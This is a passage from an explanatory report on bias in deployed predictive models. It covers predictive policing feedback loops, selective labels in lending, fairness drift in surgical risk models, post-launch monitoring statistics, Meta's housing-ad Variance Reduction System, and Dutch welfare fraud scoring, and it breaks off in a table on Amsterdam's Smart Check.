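These simulations show what an algorithm would do under certain assumptions, not what any police force did. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum answers the objection that PredPol did not forecast drug crime by explaining that she and Isaac chose drugs because health surveys offered an independent measure of drug use. Their estimates placed drug use at people's homes, which is only roughly right, but Lum points out that the feedback loop would appear even if those estimates were wrong. The loop depends on the assumption that patrols find more crime, and the 20% figure was hypothetical.

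The Los Angeles police took part in a randomised trial between November 2011 and January 2013. Officers in three divisions received daily maps of 20 target squares chosen by either PredPol's algorithm or a human analyst, and did not know which. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between the two kinds of map. Arrests were about twice as common in the algorithm's squares as in the analysts', but those squares also had more crime, and arrests per crime were no higher.

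The Markup's *Does Predictive Police Technology Contribute to Bias* (2020) points out that Brantingham and Mohler founded PredPol. The trial is still good evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more biased than the analysts' maps, at least in the short run, but it can't show whether both were biased. It is also a weak test for a feedback loop, because the two kinds of map alternated within the same divisions. Records from patrols guided by one kind would presumably have been available to both afterwards. The algorithm used data on burglaries and car crime, which victims usually report, and Brantingham and colleagues warn that using data on arrests or discretionary offences might give worse results.

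The Markup's *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021) analysed more than 5.9 million PredPol forecasts for dozens of US police agencies. It found persistent differences in race and income between the neighbourhoods the software targeted and those it did not. But The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) explains that the journalists could not tell whether officers had gone to the targeted places, so the forecasts are evidence of unequal targeting but not of a feedback loop.

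*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) provides better evidence on the loop. The study covers an unnamed US jurisdiction with more than a million people. In November 2019, the police there added two types of burglary to the crimes that PredPol used, which changed the squares on officers' maps. The software kept calculating the squares for the old list of crimes in the background, so Jabri could compare squares that officers saw with similar squares that they would have seen if the list had not changed.

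Putting a square on the map reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 squares, compared with an average of 9.3. For these crimes the loop corrects itself, since patrols deter crime and the lower count reduces the next forecast. Calls about gunfire, which PredPol also used, roughly doubled, rising by about 0.5 per 1,000 squares. That part of the loop reinforces itself, but the increase is much smaller than the drop in serious crime. Traffic incidents seemed to rise too, though the evidence was weaker. PredPol did not use them here, but a department that used such offences in its forecasts could create the kind of loop Lum and Isaac simulated.

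The direction of the bias also depends on the city. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of patrols with Baltimore's crime records, comparing PredPol's algorithm with hot-spot policing, which sends officers where crimes have clustered. Both methods concentrated patrols over time. PredPol had the smallest average racial gap in patrols in five of eight scenarios, but its bias tended to grow faster than the bias of a hot-spot method using the same year of records. In some scenarios the patrols drifted towards White neighbourhoods. A police force that replaces prediction software with hot-spot maps would therefore still need to check for a feedback loop.

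### Selective labels

A bank usually can't learn whether the people it turned down would have repaid. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes this as a selective labels problem, in which past decisions hide some people's outcomes. A court can observe whether defendants reoffend before trial only if it releases them, and a doctor may find a disease only after ordering a test. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists further cases in hiring, child welfare and financial auditing.

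Selective labels can hide a gap completely. In the earlier example, a bank lent to everyone who scored 80%, and its true positive rates were 80% in group A and 50% in group B. But the bank sees repayments only from its borrowers, and 80% of borrowers in each group repaid. It has no record that 10 of the people it refused in A and 16 in B would have repaid.

If the bank calculates the true positive rate from its borrowers alone, it misses the 30-point gap and gets 100% for both groups, because it approved every borrower who repaid. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) warns that testing a model only on approved cases can be highly misleading, particularly about fairness. The bank can still measure the gap in selection rates, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes, because that doesn't require repayment data.

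Retraining a lending model on a bank's repayment records can create a new bias, because the bank discovers only one kind of mistake. If it lends to people who can't repay, their defaults will lower the next model's scores for similar applicants. But the bank doesn't find out when people it refused would have repaid, so the records contain nothing to raise their scores.

Small groups are more likely to be wrongly excluded by chance. Suppose 80% of people in each of two groups would repay a loan, and a bank stops lending to a group if fewer than 70% of its first borrowers repay. A group with 100 borrowers has less than a 1% chance of falling below 70% by bad luck, while a group with 10 has a 12% chance. Once the bank stops lending to a group, it gets no new repayment data that could reveal the mistake.

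The usual statistical correction gives more weight to borrowers who resemble the people the bank refused. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that such corrections often fail, even if the data include everything the decision-makers knew. If loan officers always refuse a certain kind of applicant, there are no similar borrowers to reweight. The researchers suggest replacing the missing outcomes with experts' decisions when the experts consistently agree. This is reasonable for patients so obviously healthy that no doctor would test them. But if the experts share a prejudice, their decisions would put it into the training data.

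*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* considers a different method, which uses a second model to predict the missing outcomes so that the developer can estimate fairness for everyone who applied. But the second model has to learn from the people the bank accepted, so it may be least reliable for those the bank refused.

A current police programme could have the same problem. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes how the US Border Patrol uses AI to scan licence-plate reader records and flag "suspicious" driving patterns so that officers can stop the cars. Officers can learn from these stops how often a flag was right, but not how many unflagged drivers were breaking the law, so the stops are not enough to test whether the software is better at finding offenders in one group than in another.

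### Changes in the population and its records

A model can also become inaccurate because the world has changed since its developers collected the data. One example is EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes a study of 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, in which EuroSCORE increasingly overestimated the risk. Over that period, the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while the share of patients who died fell from 4.1% to 2.8%.

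This becomes a fairness problem when the change is larger for one group. For instance, if safer surgery reached one group's hospitals first, a model that was well calibrated for both groups at launch would no longer be well calibrated for both.

Records can change even if the thing they measure does not. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from web searches, consistently overestimated them from 2011 to 2014. Lum and Isaac report that many people blame Google's search suggestions, which had begun offering flu-related searches to people who didn't have flu. In Baltimore, arrests fell after the 2015 protests over Freddie Gray's death in police custody, partly because the police pulled back, while homicides and shootings rose. A model trained on those arrests could have rated the city as safer even though it had become more dangerous.

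The most detailed evidence on how such changes affect groups comes from Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*. They call the problem fairness drift, meaning change over time in how a model's errors are distributed between groups. They used 1,739,666 surgical cases from US veterans' hospitals between 2013 and 2023. They trained models on the 2013 cases to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days, then tested the models every quarter for the next ten years.

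Software monitored the calibration of a second version of each model across all patients and adjusted the scores when calibration got worse. It made two adjustments for the mortality model, four for pneumonia and six for readmission. The table shows the main changes.

| Model and measure | Groups | Gap without updates | Effect of updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission, accuracy | Women and men | Widened | Returned the gap to near its original size |
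| Mortality, accuracy | Women and men | Widened | Reduced the widening |
| Pneumonia, accuracy | Women and men | Widened | No clear effect |
| Pneumonia, accuracy | Black and White patients | Widened | More accurate for both, but the gap remained |
| Pneumonia, calibration | Women and men | Narrowed | Kept the gap from narrowing |

The gap between men and women in the last row narrowed only because the original pneumonia model's calibration got worse for men while staying about the same for women. Updating the model helped men more than women, so it left a larger gap in later years than leaving the model unchanged. Men accounted for 91% of the cases among these veterans, so an update that improves the overall figures may do little for women.

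Updating could also improve some measures while harming another. Updating the readmission model restored its accuracy and calibration, but the model then flagged a smaller share of actual readmissions than it had originally. A hospital that cared most about finding at-risk patients might have preferred the old version.

Davis and colleagues built these models for the study, following the design of a widely used surgical risk calculator, so the results do not show that a deployed product caused harm. They also tested many measures without correcting for the number of tests, although they used a stricter threshold for significance than usual. Even so, ten years of data from real patients are good evidence that gaps can change without any change to the model, and that routine updates will not reliably close them.

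Drift can also be sudden. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, changes in patients and their symptoms increased alerts from a sepsis-detection model by 43%, and its users temporarily turned it off. More recently, *MySurgeryRisk Model Predictions of Postoperative Complications and Mortality* reported that the patients used to test a surgical-risk model differed considerably from those used to develop it, possibly because of the pandemic. The model still performed poorly for some groups, such as patients transferred from other hospitals.

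### Changes in how people respond

A useful medical model should change what doctors do, but this also changes the data. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* explains that using T-MACS, a model for assessing heart patients, can make it less accurate by altering the link between patients' symptoms and their outcomes.

Suppose patients with a certain test result have a 30% risk of a serious complication, and prompt treatment lowers it to 10%. A hospital introduces a model that alerts doctors to every patient with a risk above 25%. On the wards that mainly treat group A, doctors treat patients promptly after every alert, but the wards that mainly treat group B are too short of staff to respond. If the two groups are the same size, the new records show a complication rate of 20% among patients with this test result. A model retrained on those records will stop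 issuing alerts for the result, although untreated patients in both groups still have a 30% risk. Group A's patients will lose the alerts that led to their prompt treatment, and group B's patients will get no alerts even if their wards later hire enough staff.

The way staff respond to a model can also create a gap that is not in its output. In the jurisdiction that Jabri studied, PredPol chose places rather than people, and officers had instructions to patrol its squares as they normally would. When a square was on the map, arrests of White people for serious violent crime fell, but arrests of Black people did not fall in proportion. Arrests of Black people for traffic offences, where officers have more discretion, appeared to rise. Jabri considers this consistent with racially unequal enforcement, though the arrest data can't rule out that patrols deterred some people more than others.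 Testing only which squares the software chose would not have revealed the difference in arrests.

The people a system assesses can also adapt to it. Jabri found no sign that offenders moved to neighbouring squares, perhaps because the squares changed every shift and were hard to predict. Job applicants often know more about how they will be assessed. If they learn that a screening tool favours certain words, they can add those words to their CVs, and people who can afford professional advice will probably do so first. The words would then be a weaker sign of skill and a stronger sign of wealth, which could make them a proxy for a protected group even if they were harmless when the developer tested them. A fairness test at launch covers only a population that has not yet had a reason to adapt to the system.

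## Monitoring a system in use and refining its data

An organisation can catch these changes only if it keeps measuring its system's performance for each group after launch. In a repeating cycle, staff log what the system does, compare its errors between groups at regular intervals, and investigate any gap that exceeds a set limit. They then fix the cause, retrain the model if necessary, and test the new version before it replaces the old one.

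### Logs, limits and the power to stop

For each person, the log should hold the inputs as the model received them, the score, the model version, the staff's decision and, later, the outcome. A hospital that stored only scores and outcomes couldn't tell whether patients in one group missed out on extra care because the model scored them too low or because doctors ignored their high scores.

Outcomes often arrive late. A lender may wait two years to learn whether a borrower repays, but it can meanwhile watch figures such as each group's selection rate, its share of missing entries and how often staff overrule the score. A sudden change in one of these is a reason to check early whether the errors have become less equal, though it doesn't prove that they have.

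The organisation should choose its limits for gaps before it sees any results, because a manager who knows about a seven-point gap will be tempted to set the limit at eight. When a gap crosses the limit, the log often helps to find the cause.

| What the log shows for one group | Likely cause | First repair to try |
|---|---|---|
| An input's values changed suddenly | A new form, code or test changed the records | Correct the input or retire the feature |
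| The same scores now go with different outcomes | The population or its treatment changed | Retrain on recent data |
| Scores match the recorded outcomes but not an independent measure | The target is biased | Relabel cases or replace the target |
| Scores look right, but final decisions differ | Staff respond differently to the scores | Change instructions or staffing, not the model |
| Outcomes are missing for nearly everyone the system turned down | Selective labels | Take a random sample |

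Somebody must also have the authority to switch the system off. That authority should not belong only to the team that built it or the manager whose costs it reduces, since both have reasons to wait. At St George's, some staff knew what the program contained and did not report it. A named official outside the development team should be able to suspend the system immediately, and the people who use it should have a direct way to reach that official. Users also need a fallback, such as the previous version or manual review, because a hospital that turns off a flawed sepsis alert without replacing it may harm more patients than the alert did.

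A known bias can persist if nobody has to act on it. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* (Nakagomi, 2026) gives the example of pulse oximeters, which fail to detect low blood oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in White patients. This bias persisted for well over a decade after researchers documented it.

### Telling a real change from noise

Suppose a hospital uses a model to flag patients who are likely to return unexpectedly. In one quarter, 200 patients from group B return, and the model had flagged 160 of them, a true positive rate of 80%. Next quarter's rate will probably differ even if the model works exactly as before, because different people will fall ill. The usual approximation for the 95% margin of error is

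1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.055

or about 5.5 percentage points. A fall to 75% may therefore be noise. A comparison between two quarters is less certain still, because both figures vary. With 200 cases in each, the margin for the difference is about 8 points.

Only true cases count towards the 200. If a tenth of patients return, the hospital needs data on 2,000 members of group B to get that many. To reduce the margin to 2 points, it would need about 1,540 true cases, or more than 15,000 patients.

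Pooling four quarters gives the hospital 800 cases and a margin of 2.8 points, which helps to detect gradual changes. A lasting four-point fall would mean eight extra missed patients a quarter, which could easily be chance, but 32 over a year, which chance would rarely produce. However, pooling can also hide a sudden change. If the rate is 80% for three quarters and 70% in the fourth, the figure for the year is 77.5%, which is within the margin. It makes sense to check both the quarterly and yearly figures, with a wider limit for the quarterly one.

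A group with only 20 true cases has a margin of error of more than 17 points. Merging it with other small groups would give a steadier figure but could hide a problem that affects just one of them, as in LinkedIn's race checks. Statisticians can instead move each group's figure towards the overall average, adjusting the smallest groups most. This also steadies the figures, but it makes a real problem in a small group look smaller than it is. With so few cases, staff may learn more by reading the records of the four or five patients the model missed.

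Frequent checks also produce false alarms. A hospital that compares six groups on four measures each quarter makes 24 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold it should expect about one false alarm per quarter even if nothing has changed. It can reduce false alarms by acting only on gaps that are large enough to matter and that appear again in new data.

Bias checks leave out some groups. *Bias Mitigation in Primary Health Care Artificial Intelligence Models* (Sasseville, Ouellet and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 17 studies that tried to assess or reduce bias. Twelve considered race or ethnicity and ten sex, but only one considered disability.

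### Repairing the data

The most direct way to observe outcomes that go unseen when people follow a system's advice is to override that advice for a small random sample of cases. A lender can approve some applicants it would normally refuse, a benefits office can investigate some claims with low risk scores, and a hospital can test some patients whom the model rates as healthy.

The lender can limit its losses by sampling more heavily from applicants just below the cut-off, provided it records each applicant's chance of selection.

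| Position of applicants | Number | Chance of random approval | Approved | Repaid | Estimated number who would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the cut-off | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 120 | 600 |
| Further below | 9,000 | 1% | 90 | 18 | 1,800 |

Each sampled person in the first row represents five applicants, and each one in the second represents 100, so about 2,400 of the 10,000 would repay. If 5,600 of the borrowers whom the lender approved in the normal way also repay, the model's true positive rate for this group is 5,600 / (5,600 + 2,400), or 70%. The lender's ordinary records would have given 100%. The 70% estimate is rough because 18 sampled people account for three quarters of the 2,400, and its 95% range is about 64% to 77%. The lender can now estimate the rate for other groups in the same way and compare the results.

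In this example, 152 of the 290 sampled borrowers default, which costs the lender money and may leave the borrowers with debts and a damaged credit record. Smaller loans would reduce the harm, but they may be easier to repay, which would make the outcomes less comparable. Random fraud investigations burden honest claimants, although they spread the burden evenly. In criminal justice, a judge could hardly release dangerous defendants at random.

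Where random selection is unacceptable, differences in leniency between officials can sometimes replace it. If cases reach loan officers more or less by chance, a lenient officer's approvals show what happens to applicants whom a strict one would have refused. This method gives no information about applicants whom every officer refuses.

Relabelling replaces a recorded outcome with a better measure. A hospital can begin by asking two doctors, who see neither the score nor the patient's group, to re-examine a random sample of cases. Suppose the records list 200 of the sampled patients from each group as free of an illness, but the doctors find it in 10 from group A and 30 from group B. The error rates are 5% and 15%, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The hospital should use the corrected labels for testing first, because otherwise it can't tell whether a later repair worked.

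Outside evidence can also show that labels need checking. Sasseville and colleagues describe a model of postpartum depression built on records from Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people with low incomes. The records showed higher rates in White women, but population surveys suggested that this might be because the illness went undetected more often in Black women. Reweighting the records reduced the bias more than removing race as a variable did.

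Other repairs add missing records. A hospital may not learn about a readmission if the patient goes to a different hospital, so people who live far away can look healthier than they are. Insurance claims could fill that gap. Other missing information is already in patients' files. In one study that Sasseville and colleagues reviewed, software extracted vital signs from free-text notes and reduced the missing data by 31%. Another study found that records of asthmatic children from poorer families had more gaps, and that models made more errors for them. New records help only if their labels are sound. In Ceccon and colleagues' experiments, biased labels did far more harm than a shortage of people from the disadvantaged group.

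A feature's meaning can also change over time. When almost every household had a landline, having one revealed little about a person's age. Now most people with landlines are older, so a lender that still treats a landline as a sign of stability is using a proxy for age, even though its model hasn't changed. A developer can find such features by repeating the proxy tests on recent applicants and checking whether each feature still predicts the outcome as well as it did at launch. If removing a feature barely affects accuracy, the developer should drop it and check that the gap between groups has narrowed.

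Trying to correct a model's bias can make the model worse. Sasseville and colleagues report that an attempt to correct a heart disease model for differences between groups widened the gaps in false positives and false negatives and left the model miscalibrated overall. A careful developer therefore runs a new version alongside the old one, so that it scores the same people without affecting decisions. The developer then records what changed and why, which data the new version used, the results for each group, and who approved the release. If a gap appears later, a reviewer can use these records to check whether it began with that change.

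### Meta's housing adverts

Meta's system for housing adverts on Facebook and Instagram is a rare example of continuing correction with published targets and an outside reviewer. A landlord chooses the audience for an advert, but Meta's software decides who in that audience sees it. Whenever there is space to show a user an advert, the software runs an auction, and the advert with the highest total value wins:

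total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will click, or do whatever else the advertiser wants. If the software predicts fewer clicks from one group, the advert will win fewer auctions for that group's members, even if the landlord wants to reach everyone.

Researchers led by Ali and Sapiezynski first demonstrated such skew when they ran pairs of adverts with the same targeting and found that delivery differed by sex and race. The US housing department charged Meta with discrimination in 2019, and in June 2022 the Justice Department sued and settled at the same time. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing, paid a penalty of $115,054 and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System, which started in January 2023.

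The system compares an advert's actual audience with its eligible audience, meaning the recently active users who fit the advertiser's criteria. It counts impressions, which are individual displays of an advert, and calculates

variance = ½ × the sum over all groups of |eligible share − delivered share|

If women account for 50% of the eligible audience but 60% of an advert's impressions, the variance for sex is ½ × (10 + 10), or 10%. This is the share of impressions that would have to move between groups to match the eligible audience. Users who saw more adverts of any kind in the previous 30 days count for more in the eligible shares.

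Meta takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates their race with BISG, assigning people to a group if their probability of belonging to it exceeds 50%. While an advert runs, the system raises or lowers the advert's bid for particular users. Suppose a flat's advert has a bid of 20 and a quality score of 0.1, and the best rival advert has a total value of 0.4. If the estimated action rate is 2%, the flat's advert has a total value of 0.5 and wins. If the rate is 1%, its total value is 0.3 and it loses, but doubling the bid would raise the total value to 0.5.

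The software that adjusts the bids receives a numerical summary of each user and the latest variance, but not anyone's sex or race. It has learned which adjustments tend to reduce the variance. It presumably relies on features in the summary that correlate with group membership, which would mean Meta is using proxies to correct the skew.

The targets set the share of housing adverts whose variance had to stay within 10% or 5%, and became stricter over time. The results below are for adverts with at least 300 impressions and come from the 2023 and 2024 *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* reports by Guidehouse, the consulting firm that served as the reviewer.

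| Variance limit | Target, early 2023 | Result, January–April 2023 | Target, 2024 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 80.6% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, 5% | 68.5% | 78.1% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 69.7% | 75.6% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 48.5% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Meta met every target in both periods, though about 16% of the adverts still had a variance above 10% for race in 2024. Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's exactly, which is unsurprising because Guidehouse recalculated them from totals that Meta supplied. Guidehouse also tested the calculation on invented data. The random noise that Meta adds for privacy raised the average variance from 5.0% to 6.7%, which suggests that the noise makes Meta's results look worse. The results also depended on the 50% cut-off for BISG, which Guidehouse accepted as standard practice.

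Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran a more independent test. They bought the same adverts with and without the housing label that switches the system on, and showed them to separate but similar audiences of North Carolina voters. The adverts were for things like hair products, golf and colleges, because Meta can reject housing adverts that lack the label. In all 18 tests on race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. For sex, the variance was below 5% even without the system in 15 of 18 tests.

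The researchers couldn't see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the corrected adverts. Those adverts were therefore likely to look close to that estimate. The tests are good evidence that the system makes very different adverts reach similar audiences, but weaker evidence that those audiences match the eligible one.

With the system on, adverts also reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12%. In four of six tests with the hair advert, both groups compared saw less of it. This is called levelling down, and the settlement's targets did nothing to prevent it.

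Imana and colleagues identify two other weaknesses in the targets. Showing an advert once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman gives equal impressions, so it could count as perfectly balanced. The targets also count small and large campaigns equally. In a sample of political adverts, the largest 19% received 79% of all impressions. If housing adverts followed a similar pattern, Meta could have left the largest campaigns uncorrected and still met an 81% target, though the researchers do not show that it did. They recommend counting people instead of impressions and setting separate targets for large campaigns.

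An alternative to Meta's system splits an advert's budget between separate campaigns for different groups. When tested, it reached more people in every group than Meta's did and cost advertisers less. *Into the Unknown* (2026) considers how advertisers could split their budgets this way themselves when demographic data are missing.

In October 2023, Meta voluntarily extended the system to US job and credit adverts (Austin, 2023, *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*). It seems to have worked less well there. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair advert as housing, 43–44% of its impressions went to Black users. With a job or credit label, the share was 55–60%, closer to the 60–65% without correction. They tested only one advert this way, but Meta had no binding targets for job or credit adverts.

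Under the settlement, Meta had to report every four months and, if it missed a target, explain the likely cause and the remedy. After two misses in a row, the government could begin a dispute process that might end in court. The reviewer had no power to halt the system.

These obligations lasted four years, until 27 June 2026, when the government's promise not to bring related lawsuits also ended. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* docket showed no extension as of November 2025. In December 2023, Meta promised to keep posting the reviewer's reports with its announcement, but by July 2026 it had added nothing further there, including any notice that the term had ended. The U.S. Department of Justice's page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists only five reports.

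Meta's help page on housing, job and finance adverts barely changed that summer, according to ConductAtlas (2026), but the page does not cover the delivery system. It is unclear whether Meta still corrects housing adverts, or how well. Researchers could find out by repeating the paired tests, which require no access to Meta's data. The Fair Housing Act applies to the adverts whether or not Meta still corrects them.

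### Duties after launch

The EU's AI Act makes parts of the monitoring cycle compulsory for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring, benefits and policing. Providers, the companies that supply the systems, must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. If a system continues to learn after its release, they must also reduce the risk that biased outputs will feed back into its future inputs. This second duty may not cover a model that its developer retrains by hand once a year, but the general duty to monitor still would.

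Organisations that use high-risk systems must also monitor them and assign people to oversee them. If they have reason to think a system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which is too short for many purposes. For example, a lender that deleted its logs then could not compare its scores with defaults two years later. The monitoring duty doesn't specifically require organisations to measure error rates by group. Some organisations must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights, but Nakagomi points out that this assessment, like Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, takes place largely before or at deployment.

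None of these duties applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the amendment that created Article 4a, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Systems on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, though public authorities have a separate deadline. The exemption could discourage developers from making thorough repairs, because a significant design change would end it.

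The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise specified changes to an AI medical device in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. Without a plan, a manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes, sets out how it will collect data and retrain, test and release each update, and assesses the risks. For example, a plan could let the manufacturer retrain a sepsis model when the true positive rate for any group falls below a limit, provided the new version passes agreed tests.

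These plans are optional, and a change outside the plan, such as predicting a different outcome, would probably need a new review. They also cover only medical devices, so the FDA may never review software that predicts costs or allocates nurses.

The best recent figures on how many organisations check for bias come from American hospitals. In *Health Affairs* in January 2025, Nong and colleagues reported that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models in 2023. Of those, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on their own patients, but only 44% had tested them for bias. In a later federal survey, about three quarters reported evaluating models for bias in 2024. Both surveys rely on hospitals' own answers, and a hospital could answer yes after a single check at launch. The share that regularly compares errors between groups is probably much lower.

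## Welfare fraud scoring: attempts to find and correct bias

Welfare offices can't check every claim in detail, so many use software to choose whom to investigate. Journalists, auditors and the offices themselves have documented several of these systems from design to withdrawal. In one of these cases, a city tested its system for bias, corrected it and then tried it on real applicants.

### Past investigations as a target

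No database records who commits welfare fraud. An office knows only what its investigators found, so developers usually train their models on past investigations.

Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 claimants each, and 100 people in each group have made an error in their claim. The office investigates 400 people from A and 200 from B, picked at random within each group, and finds 40 errors in A and 20 in B. If the developer counts everyone else's claim as correct, A seems to have twice B's error rate. Counting only the people investigated solves this, giving a rate of 10% in both groups. But if investigators search A's files more thoroughly, and find 90% of the errors there but only 50% of those in B's files, the measured rates become 9% and 5%, and the developer can't correct this from the records.

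Weerts (2026) warns in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Dutch human rights institute, that such uneven checks can also stigmatise the group that is checked more. One of the report's examples is the Dutch student finance agency, whose checks on grants for students living away from home fell disproportionately on students with a non-European migration background.

The label may also combine fraud with honest mistakes. If hidden income and a misunderstood rule both count as a "hit", a model can learn to flag people who struggle with forms.

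### The Dutch childcare benefits model

Until 2020 the benefits department of the Dutch tax authority used a risk classification model to pick out claims for childcare and rent benefits that might contain fraud or mistakes. Çapkurt (2025) names Deloitte as the model's developer in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering*, a study of legal protection against risk profiling. Parliament wanted tougher action on fraud, and the department introduced the model quickly, without the necessary professional safeguards.

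The department explicitly used nationality as a risk indicator, in place of something it had not measured, so it didn't need another feature to reveal who was foreign. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and it later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that the model had unjustifiably infringed people's privacy.

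Deleting nationality would probably not have removed the disparity. People with high scores were disproportionately city residents without Dutch nationality, with a family income under €20,000, no partner, several children in care, many hours of care and a long journey to the childcare provider. Some of these features could have helped reveal nationality. Several also make a claim larger or more complicated, which gives an honest parent more chances to make a mistake.

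According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families in debt and pushed some into poverty. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

The model caused only part of this harm. It selected claims for manual checks, and harsh rules made those checks ruinous. Parents had to supply annual statements, records of hours and proof of payment, sometimes for several years at once. For years, a parent who couldn't account for a small part of the costs could have to repay the whole year's benefit. If officials decided that a parent had acted intentionally or with gross negligence, the parent could not get a payment plan. An unbiased model would have spread the harm more evenly,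 but it would still have sent some families into this system.

Some families came under suspicion in other ways, such as through investigations of suspected organised fraud. The accounting firm PwC found that the risk scores of 139 people had helped prompt one such investigation, but could not establish whether anyone lost benefits as a result. PwC also couldn't determine how often a high score had put someone on the tax authority's internal fraud register, so nobody can now tell how much of the harm came from the model.

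The tax authority also used the scores to train other models until 2019, so a later model could have inherited the effect of nationality even if nationality was not one of its inputs. Half the people on the fraud register were also on a watch list, and for a long time afterwards staff manually reviewed every claim or change they submitted.

### Rotterdam

From 2017, Rotterdam scored its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients with a model that the consulting firm Accenture helped build. Lighthouse Reports (2023), a group of investigative journalists, found that the model took 315 inputs, including age, gender and language skills. PS News (2023) reported that the city had trained it on 12,707 past investigations. Language ability is an obvious proxy for ethnicity. A welfare office may have good reason to record it, since it affects what help a person needs to find work, but that does not make it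 evidence of fraud.

Most outside auditors see only a system's inputs and outputs. Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED obtained the model itself, along with its code and training data, through freedom of information law. Officials also sent them some key information by accident, according to Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*. The reporters could rebuild the scoring process, change only one characteristic in a profile, such as gender or language ability, and see how the score changed. They could also compare scores across groups.

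They found that the model discriminated by ethnicity and gender and was also inaccurate. It gave higher scores to women, parents and non-native Dutch speakers, among others. The reconstruction is strong evidence about the scores but weaker evidence about how many people the city investigated because of them, since officials considered the scores but did not have to follow them. Investigations could have severe consequences. Lighthouse Reports describes home visits in which investigators reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes, and small errors that led to benefit cuts or large repayment demands.

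Rotterdam admitted that it had never run code to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. France's family benefits agency, CNAF, confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

The Pulitzer Center reported that Rotterdam paused its system in 2021, after government-backed auditors found that residents couldn't tell whether it had flagged them and that some of its data risked producing biased results. The 2023 investigation, which some accounts say ended the system, may have made the pause permanent.

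Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that the city could have identified the bias by examining the model's input categories before using it. This is convincing here because the categories included gender and language skills. In November 2023 a committee convened by Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, gave cities three recommendations in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues). It advised them to profile welfare recipients only under strict conditions, to add random checks so that new records would not just reflect the cases the model had selected, and to avoid the type of model Rotterdam had used because it was too hard to explain.

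### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019, hoping to avoid such failures. At the time, caseworkers screened each new welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could request bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. Smart Check was meant to take over the first screening, flag fewer people and be right more often. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and hoped to spare up to 125 people from debt collection, since people must repay any excess benefits they receive.

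The model used 15 features, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses an applicant had on file. Its developers left out gender, nationality and age, and also postcode, which they recognised as a possible proxy for ethnicity. They chose a type of model whose scores are relatively easy to explain.

The city dropped age and other variables after consulting its Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates. The council still rejected the project. In March 2022 it argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's data this way was disproportionate. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and Deloitte all approved the project.

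The model's target label, "investigation-worthy", remained a weakness. The city admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation. The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, more than half of which had the label, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the real population.

In 2022 the city ran the model on recent applications, and experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city then compared the results across groups. Lighthouse Reports later obtained totals for each group and calculated several measures for the first model.

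| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
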